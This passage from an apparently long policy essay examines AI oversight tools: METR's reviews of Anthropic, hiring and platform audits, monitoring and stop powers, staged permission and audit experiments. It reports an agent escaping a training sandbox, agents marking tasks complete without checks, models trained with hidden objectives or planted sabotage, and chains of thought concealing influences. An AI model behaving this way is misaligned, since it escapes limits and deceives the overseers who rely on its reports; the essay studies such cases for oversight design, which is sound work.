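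A review can be useful under these conditions if it tests the company's reasoning instead of certifying safety. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the most capable AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could judge this without an agreed safety threshold, but its review did not establish whether the risk was high or low.

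The company shouldn't choose the criteria for its own audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and protect those measures from gaming, while letting companies correct factual errors. A regulator should go further for the claims agent and set the limits in the rule itself. Otherwise, an insurer with a poor record on severe errors could commission an audit that measures only average accuracy.

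### What the public learns

Anthropic's dealings with METR show how much the terms of access and publication matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers had started work before the company agreed to broader access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

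On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access that the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". The company says some of what it knows about safety is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so evaluators would see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

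METR had set out its own terms the day before, in its approach to risk assessment. A company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any findings depended significantly on what is missing. These terms matter most for unreleased models, since outsiders can't test them. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered the risks from agents that the companies run inside their own operations. METR reported no important redactions in it beyond those marked in the text.

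In the next assessment, METR examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

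METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. An index that combines benchmark results gave 1.9, but reasonable changes to the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

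METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning that relies on the missing evidence. This is a serious limitation because METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

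The access nevertheless revealed how close Anthropic thought AI had come to doubling the speed of its research, which no outsider could have found out. Its public report in August had described the speed-up as significant but still less than a factor of 2, a defensible statement that concealed how small the gap was thought to be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

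In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought the company might have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published two months earlier, Gyges (2026) answered that question with a flat no. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

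METR can partly answer the objection about independence. It runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It also said that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold, which is some evidence that friendships didn't decide the result. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. METR could report that evidence was missing, but it couldn't make Anthropic publish it, change a safety measure or renew the access next year. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

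A regulator can improve on these terms by taking away the company's power to redact. The auditor of the claims agent could send the full report to the regulator, which would decide what to leave out of the public version. Claimants need to know how often the agent wrongly refuses people like them, but they don't need to know how it detects fraud, and publishing that would help fraudsters.

### New York's hiring audits

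Local Law 144, the New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, relies almost entirely on publication. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and ethnic group, and divides each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and continue using the tool.

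*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets any of these conditions, and someone looking at a website can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

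Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, also from 2024. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and tool suppliers. Knowledge is split in the same way between the insurer and its agent's provider. The law places the duty on the employer, who may have no way to make the supplier cooperate.

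The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department acted mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three-quarters never reached the department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

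The fines for using an unaudited tool could add up to more than half a million dollars in a year, though they are often described as trivial. They are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The fines failed to deter employers because there was almost no chance of being caught. Complaints were unlikely to change that, since rejected candidates usually don't know that a tool was involved.

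### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has more demanding rules and a better-equipped enforcer. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, can't serve for more than ten years in a row, and can't charge a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. It must also publish the audit.

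The first reports appeared in late 2024, many of them from the large accountancy firms. Auditors gave a separate conclusion on each legal duty, finding platforms compliant with many duties and in breach of others. Under the Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and several platforms received a negative opinion. Because such an opinion can result from anything from one missing notice to a serious failure to manage risk, the conclusions on individual duties are far more informative.

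Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a handful of very large clients could capture the audit firms they paid. The number of negative opinions suggests that auditors were not simply captured, but platforms could still influence the audits in a subtler way. The Act does not define terms such as "reasonable" and "effective", so auditors had to rely partly on the platforms' own interpretations and benchmarks. Even an honest auditor could therefore measure a platform against a standard that the platform helped to write. Auditors said the lack of settled criteria limited their conclusions, and some declined to reach a conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating.

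In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and for failures in advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. It had opened the case two years earlier and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audits came out. The Commission's own investigators produced this case, though the audits may help with later ones.

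### Whether audits only legitimise

A company that has passed a weak audit can use it to reassure customers and resist stricter rules, which may leave the public worse off than if there had been no audit. Goodman and Trehu called this danger "audit-washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund. Gyges similarly argues that presenting METR as a check on Anthropic undermines efforts at real oversight.

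The usual reply is that weak criteria and weak enforcement are to blame, and the Gujarat trial is the best evidence for this. Before the reform, more than a quarter of the audits there certified readings that broke the limit, which is close to what the critics describe. The reform kept the audits and the pollution limits but changed the auditors' incentives, and emissions fell. Audits can evidently change conduct when auditors gain nothing by lying and a regulator is willing to punish the violations they find.

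New York's experience is also consistent with the reply. The law set no pass mark, its definition let employers exempt themselves, and the department overlooked most of the apparent breaches. But this evidence can't confirm the reply, because nobody has compared hiring under this law with hiring under a stricter version, and neither the New York studies nor the European audit reports measure whether candidates or users suffered less harm.

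The reply also assumes that lawmakers will fix the weaknesses. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, despite decades of scandals in accounting and credit rating. After the scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US securities regulator urged lawmakers to make rotation of auditors compulsory, but lawmakers did not adopt the proposal. Companies have good reason to oppose such rules, and the people who would benefit are scattered. If politics usually produces weak audits, a critic can reasonably judge audits by those weak examples.

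The reply is fairly convincing for the claims agent, because reviewers can count wrong settlements much as engineers can measure smoke. It is weaker for the risks METR examines, because random assignment and a central pool would make METR's successors more independent but would still leave them without an agreed measure of the danger.

A regulator can reduce the risk of false reassurance by deciding beforehand what happens when a system fails an audit. If an audit finds more severe errors than permitted, an insurer might have to go back to having staff decide that type of claim within a week, and tell everyone whose refusal the fault could have affected. The insurer then can't defend itself merely by saying it was audited.

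### Regulators' capacity

Independent auditors reduce a regulator's workload, but the regulator still needs staff to assign them, recheck their work, read their reports and act on the findings. If 50 insurers use AI agents to handle claims and each has a quarterly audit, rechecking a fifth of the files takes 14,000 hours a year, or about eight full-time reviewers. A national regulator can afford that, and fees from the audited insurers could pay for it.

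Overseeing the developers of general-purpose models requires rarer skills. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents effectively takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. They add that the AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that agents blur the boundary between the two bodies' responsibilities and may delay intervention.

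The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission. Only some of them can be available to examine models, because they include lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and the office also promotes AI research and adoption. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the staff now have enforcement work as well as guidance to write.

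METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff such examinations require. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. A team of 20 specialists, each working 44 weeks a year, could in principle complete about 32 such assessments annually. But METR examined one question at one company. If a full examination covered ten such questions, from cybersecurity to incident handling, the same team could examine about three companies a year.

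## Monitoring during operation and staged permission

A team that can examine three companies a year will see very little of what their AI systems do between visits. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. Monitoring can cover the time between visits. For the claims agent, it would include a log of its actions, automatic alerts about suspicious decisions, and reports of serious incidents. Regulators can combine monitoring with a power to stop the agent and limits on what it may do without approval.

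### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between the deployer and the provider. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

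Reed and colleagues describe most of these as duties of care. The deployer guarantees that a monitoring system exists, but not that it will prevent harm. The duty to suspend is absolute, yet the Act doesn't specify how much evidence should trigger it. An insurer can't stop its agent at every alert, so a regulator might set a numerical threshold.

Suppose the insurer has to suspend the agent when staff confirm four severe errors in one week. An agent that averages one a week, the most the regulator allows, would reach four by chance about once a year. If a fault raised the average to five a week, the rule would stop the agent in the first week about 73% of the time. A trigger of two errors would catch the fault sooner, but in about one week in four it would also stop an agent that averages the permitted one error a week.

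Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Some of the data may come from deployers. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Refusing a claim because of the claimant's ethnicity could therefore qualify.

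The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The claims agent would settle more than 21,000 claims in 15 days, so the insurer needs something faster than incident reports to stop the harm, although the reports can help authorities investigate and warn others.

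Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties don't apply yet and probably won't cover household claims, so an insurance regulator that wants to impose them on the claims agent would have to write its own rules.

### What to watch and record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed what makes monitoring difficult in its report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which for the claims agent might cover the following questions.

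| Category | Question for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still settle claims correctly? |
| Operations | Do its databases and payment links work without interruption? |
| Human factors | Do claimants and handlers understand what it tells them? |
| Security | Are fraudsters manipulating it? |
| Compliance | Do its refusals follow insurance and equality law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are some groups losing out across the whole market? |

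The report lists problems but doesn't measure how common each one is or test any solutions. Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor, how often, and how monitoring differs from an audit. One asked whether "continuous really mean[s] continuous".

Perhaps the hardest problem for an insurer is that it often learns the right answers late or never. If a claimant accepts a wrongful refusal, the insurer's records won't show that it was wrong. The insurer can still watch for changes in the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent normally refuses 10% of claims, or 1,000 a week. If claims are independent, the weekly number will rarely go above 1,090. An alert at that level would have about a 63% chance of detecting a rise to 11% within a week, whereas a quarterly audit would come on average 6.5 weeks after the change. But a storm or a fraud ring could also raise the refusal rate,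 so staff would have to read some files to find out whether the agent was at fault.

Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across separate systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. Even a complete record of an agent's statements can be misleading. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) analysed 45 working sessions with programming agents. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 tasks that agents marked as complete after editing, 186 had no evidence of a check between the edit and the mark.

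Khan and Kumar also found that 40 of 3,548 file changes had been requested by an agent but never succeeded. A log that records only requests would show these changes as done. The insurer should therefore log the bank's confirmation of each payment as well as the agent's instruction to pay.

The raw logs also contained what looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Khan and Kumar's prototype records events without their content. Its logs take up a fifth of the space, and each record includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so any later alteration can be detected. The sessions come from the researchers' own work, and they were promoting their design, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The design would suit routine monitoring of the claims agent, but an investigator who wants to rerun a refused claim needs the documents themselves. The insurer could keep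 these in a separate store that few people can open.

### How many alerts are false

A monitor that looks for severe errors has to find about one in 10,000 claims. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other settlements. In an average week it raises 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. In general:

false alerts per true alert = f(1 − p) ÷ (c × p)

Here p is the share of settlements with a severe error, c is the share of those errors that the monitor catches, and f is the share of other settlements that it wrongly flags. For the claims agent, this gives about 111 false alerts per true one. To reduce that to one false alert per true one, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 settlements without a severe error.

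The work is manageable despite the ratio of 111 to 1. At 15 minutes each, staff can check 101 alerts in about 25 hours, whereas rechecking all 10,000 settlements would take 2,500 hours. If the insurer holds flagged settlements until someone has checked them, about 100 claimants a week will wait a little longer for a sound decision.

The insurer could reduce false alerts by adding a second automatic check. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of severe errors but wrongly flags 10% of other settlements, and the two checks make mistakes independently. The insurer can alert staff only when both checks flag a settlement, or whenever either one does.

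The insurer could also narrow what it monitors or what the agent may do. If the agent refuses 1,000 claims a week and these refusals contain 80% of its severe errors, the insurer could monitor only refusals, or stop letting the agent refuse claims and have staff decide them.

| Arrangement | False alerts a week | Staff hours a week | Severe errors missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on all settlements | 100 | 25 | 5 |
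| Both checks must agree | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Either check can raise an alert | 1,090 | 273 | 0.5 |
| One monitor on refusals only | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Staff decide all refusals, one monitor on payments | 90 | 273 | 1, plus any that staff make |

Requiring both checks to agree before raising an alert saves 22 hours a week but doubles the number of severe errors that get through. This is probably a bad trade if a severe error means an unlawful refusal. Barring the agent from issuing refusals takes about as much time as letting either check raise an alert, but it depends less on how well the monitor works.

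If staff decided refusals, the monitor on payments would raise 500 false alerts for each true one. The ratio gets worse because payments contain fewer severe errors, so a regulator shouldn't judge a monitor by it alone.

The table's figures are right only if staff recognise every severe error the monitor flags. That is optimistic, because reviewers often approved wrong answers in experiments. If staff recognise only 60%, a single monitor on all settlements leaves about 24 severe errors a year uncorrected instead of 5. Even a monitor that flagged every severe error would leave 40% of them uncorrected, so the insurer has to test its reviewers as well.

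### Limits and the power to stop

An alert is of little use if the agent can do serious damage before anyone responds. The damage from a fault depends on how fast the agent causes harm and how long it continues:

harm = harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to stop)

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, it is designed to stop the output too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, places monitoring alongside sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, and safeguards that block certain actions.

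A stated time is useful because an outsider could test it, but the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox and run for 2.5 hours. A faster switch would save little time if most of such a delay came before the decision. A rule on stop powers should therefore also limit how long an alert can wait before someone looks at it, and name the people who may stop the agent without asking a manager.

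The claims agent settles about one claim a minute if it works around the clock. At that rate, it would settle less than one claim in 35 seconds, about 150 in two and a half hours, and about 3,800 between Friday evening and Monday morning. An insurer whose reviewers work office hours could have thousands of claims to reopen after a weekend of errors, even if it could stop the agent instantly.

Limits on an agent's actions work even when nobody notices a fault. Reed and colleagues argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough, and that firms should also restrict the agent's scope by technical means. If the payment software caps transfers made on the agent's instructions at £100,000 an hour, a fault lasting two and a half hours can cost at most £250,000. The software can enforce this cap without checking whether any particular payment is wrong.

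A cap on payments doesn't protect people whose claims the agent wrongly refuses. To protect them, the insurer could cap the number of refusals an hour, or hold every refusal letter until the next working day. Holding the letters gives reviewers time to act, although claimants who were correctly refused also have to wait.

Stopping the agent causes harm too if nobody can take over its work. At 15 minutes a claim, 10,000 claims a week would occupy about 70 full-time staff. An insurer that has let its handlers go will be reluctant to stop the agent, and a regulator may hesitate to order a stop. The rule should require the insurer to be able to stop the agent for one type of claim at a time, and to keep enough trained staff to handle the largest type.

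### Staged permission

Regulators can also widen an agent's permissions gradually as evidence about it accumulates. A pilot in Utah, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

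If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate is probably below about 3%, and 500 patients without an error lower that limit to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician spots every error. If the physician spots only 60% of them, the limits rise to about 5% and 1%. Those limits may be acceptable for a short list of acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm, but they would be far too high for drugs that can kill. In the early stages, restricting the list of permitted treatments probably protects patients more than increasing the number of reviews.

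An insurer can use the same idea to decide how many claims its agent may settle alone. If n checked claims contain no severe errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n. An agent that settles v claims a week would then cause at most about 3v/n severe errors a week on average. To keep this at or below one:

v ≤ n/3

After 300 clean claims, the agent could settle 100 a week on its own. It could settle 1,000 a week after 3,000 clean claims, and all 10,000 after 30,000. Staff would settle the remaining claims and compare the results with what the agent would have done, which adds to the evidence. If they find one severe error, the rule changes to v ≤ n/4.7, so the agent's allowance falls by more than a third.

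This approach takes at least as much checking as a single large test, but the agent can start useful work much earlier. However, the rule limits how many people the agent harms each week, not the risk to each claimant. The first 100 claimants each week may face a risk of 1%, a hundred times the regulator's limit. The insurer should therefore start with claims where it can reverse a mistake, or tell claimants about the trial and let them choose to have a person handle their claim instead.

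Evidence from one stage also has to be relevant to the next. In Utah, the system does the same task throughout, and only the physician's role changes. If the insurer moves its agent from burst-pipe claims to house-fire claims, the clean record on pipes is weak evidence about fires, so the count should start again.

### Changes after approval

A new version of the model raises the same question, since the permissions were based on the old version's performance. US medical-device law offers one way to deal with this. Since December 2022, it has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes when it approves the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

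The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes each intended change, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test it and what results it must achieve, and assesses its benefits and risks. The manufacturer can't rely on the plan to release a change that falls outside it or fails the tests.

This is stricter than telling a regulator that the model will be updated from time to time. A plan for the claims agent could allow a new model version if it passes a test on 300 pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name, and if its error rate on 1,400 other files is no higher than the previous version's. Neither test is large enough to confirm that the new version meets the limit on severe errors, so the plan could also reduce the number of claims the new version may settle alone until it has built up its own record.

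Such plans work best for a company that controls its own product. An insurer that rents its model from a provider can't describe changes the provider hasn't announced. It would need a contract that lets it keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

Vehicle regulators combine approval with monitoring on the road. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale, report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle, and correct the weaknesses they find. The car must also record when the system was switched on, when it alerted the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it.

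A broader UN regulation extends this approach to automated driving systems in general. The responsible UN working party approved a text in January 2026 that requires manufacturers to manage safety throughout a system's life. The same scheme covers both the tests before approval and the monitoring and reporting in service. Insurance regulators could likewise tie permission to reporting, so that an insurer's agent would lose its permission to settle claims alone if the insurer stopped reporting severe errors.

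### Supervising many firms at once

Some faults are visible only across firms. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, points out that when a widely used model changes, each firm may see an effect too small to prompt action. By the time someone identifies the pattern, the harm may already be widespread.

A calculation supports him. Suppose each of 50 insurers averages four severe errors a month, and an update to a shared model raises that average to six. A single insurer would see six or more in about one month in five even without the update, so it would have little reason to investigate. Across all 50, the monthly total would rise from about 200 to 300, which chance could hardly explain.

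Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to monitor outcomes such as complaints, prices and signs of fraud across firms in near real time. The FCA's systems could also sort firms' submissions, test the evidence in them and draft requests for information. They could recommend actions or prepare them for a supervisor's approval, but would not act on their own with people only observing. Human supervisors would remain responsible for decisions about intervention and enforcement.

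The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists the recommendation as one of seven for the FCA's board to consider. The review doesn't estimate how many alerts the system would raise. If 50 insurers each passed on their raw alerts, the FCA would receive about 5,000 false ones a week. It would do better to collect confirmed errors, the number of claims settled, and complaints, and to sample raw alerts to check that firms handle them properly.

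A supervisory system can also share the faults of the systems it monitors. If the insurer's agent and monitor run on the same model, a flaw that makes the agent misread a policy clause may also make the monitor approve the result.

Shared faults matter most when the insurer relies on each of two checks to catch what the other misses. If two independent checks each miss 10% of severe errors, only 1% of severe errors will get past both. But if half of each check's misses come from a weakness they share, about 5.3% will. Using two providers may help, though their models can still miss the same errors. A simple rule in the payment software, such as refusing to pay an unverified account, is less likely to fail for the same reason as a language model. The insurer can measure the overlap by planting known errors and counting how many both checks miss.

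### Cost and surveillance

Participants in the NIST workshops often mentioned the cost of monitoring, especially for agents that carry out long tasks. Checking the claims agent's alerts takes 25 hours a week, or about 1,300 hours a year. Four quarterly audits of 1,400 files take about 1,400 hours. The audits estimate the rate of ordinary mistakes, while the monitor is meant to catch severe errors in time to stop them. An insurer that has the resources for only one should choose based on which kind of error worries it more.

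Reporting to the regulator adds costs, which fall most heavily on small firms. Mills accepts that continuous reporting would require firms to supply more structured, higher-quality data. He suggests introducing it in phases, starting with the biggest risks, and giving smaller firms simpler systems or more time.

The privacy objection is more serious. To judge whether a refusal was fair, a monitor may have to read the claimant's medical records and bank statements. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, since the times and activities in a record can identify someone even when the name is removed. The insurer can limit the loss of privacy by running the monitor on its own computers, showing reviewers only the flagged files, and sending the regulator only totals.

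The log of the agent's behaviour can also show how long each person reviewing its alerts spent on a file. A manager might use it to push reviewers to work faster, which would defeat the purpose of the review. Under the AI Act, an AI system intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance can itself be high-risk. A regulator could let insurers use these logs to test whether the review process works, but forbid their use in setting individual pay or targets.

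### The incentive not to know

A deployer has a stronger incentive to avoid learning about problems when one finding can count against it under several laws. For example, Reed and colleagues note that monitoring required by the FCA may reveal bias that also breaches data protection law and the AI Act. Participants in the NIST workshops similarly complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

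If the regulator discovers one in five unreported severe errors and fines the insurer £50,000 for each one it discovers, staying silent costs the insurer £10,000 per error on average. An insurer that cares only about money will report an error only if reporting costs less than that, including the cost of any action by other regulators. The regulator can lower the fine for errors that the insurer reports promptly, or agree with other regulators to do the same. It shouldn't reduce the compensation owed to the claimant, who suffers the same loss whether or not the insurer reports the error.

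The regulator can also raise the average cost of hiding an error by checking the logs at random. If these checks raised the chance of discovery from one in five to one in two, that cost would rise to £25,000. A separate penalty for missing logs would prevent the insurer from avoiding the checks by recording less.

False alerts are useful because they show that the monitor is running. If tests show that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of settlements, an insurer that settles 10,000 claims a week should be able to show the regulator about 100 alerts a week and a record of what staff did with each one. If the insurer reports only three, the regulator has good reason to ask whether someone has made the monitor less sensitive.

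## Comparing the tools by experiment

The insurer could spend about 1,400 hours a year on quarterly audits or 1,300 on checking a monitor's alerts, but nobody has tested which would prevent more harm. Most studies examine one tool, and they use different systems and measures of success. No published study appears to have compared accuracy standards, explanations, audits and monitoring on the same deployed systems, though a few studies have compared two ways of checking the same AI systems.

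### Existing comparisons

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compared test scores with logs for 13 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. The logs revealed faulty tasks in the benchmark. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents got right on all five runs from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also revealed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar scores. Simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often, though that comparison used only 13 tasks.

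Language models did much of the reading, so the method may repeat the faults of automatic grading. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is easier than doing the task, and that people should check a sample of the labels. This is reasonable, but it means a trial of log review also has to measure mistakes in reading the logs.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied AI systems that run experiments and write research papers. In the study, a language model looked for four kinds of methodological fault in 800 cases, half of them faulty. Given only the finished paper, the model caught 47% of the faults and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound cases, which is close to guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 78% and wrongly flagged 30%.

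The finished paper is the system's own account of its work, so the experiment compares self-report with logs of the system's actions. It probably overstates how well logs reveal faults, because the researchers planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match. A real fault may be harder to spot in the logs.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' answers with their chains of thought as sources of explanation. A monitor that read only a model's answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged a misleading hint. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the answer nor the chain of thought mentioned it.

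In all three studies, whoever sees more of what the system did has the advantage. None of the studies measures whether anyone was better off as a result, and none gives both methods the same budget.

### Planted faults

A fairer comparison would give reviewers systems with known defects and count what each tool finds. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known exercise of this kind. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a system that grades answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents,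 which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could study its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

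This result fits the argument that auditors need deep access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team that could only query the model. The exercise also can't separate the value of access to the parameters from the value of access to the training data, because the successful teams had both.

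Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The largest comparison since then is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests, in four versions of a model. The versions differed in how the model had learned the behaviour and how it had learned not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and finished each attempt with ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

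With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some models, but none did as well as the best external tools. One of these internal tools, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3% because the model produced false confessions of faults, which the auditor then pursued.

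AuditBench shows that how the tools rank depends on the fault in the model. Average success fell from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. These results don't refute the case for deep access, because the auditor never saw the training data that the three successful teams had. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the auditor ignored or misread, so a regulator should test each tool with the people or systems that will use it.

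In a more recent exercise, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 human auditors 22 records of work on ten research questions. Ten records were clean and 12 contained planted faults. The auditors had 90 minutes for each of their 104 audits and could use AI assistants. They fully identified 17% of the faults they encountered and did not distinguish faulty records from clean ones significantly better than chance. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32%. One researcher planted all the faults, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of fault.

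### How many faults a comparison needs

Suppose one tool detects 60% of faults and another detects 80%. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart with a two-sided 5% test, each tool needs:

n = (1.960 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 82 faults

Here 0.7 is the average of the two detection rates. There are six pairs among the four tools, and correcting for six comparisons raises the number to about 126.

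Testing both tools on the same faults can reduce the work. If the better tool finds everything the other one finds and more, about 37 shared faults are enough. If their misses are unrelated, sharing the faults doesn't reduce the work, and the trial needs about 84.

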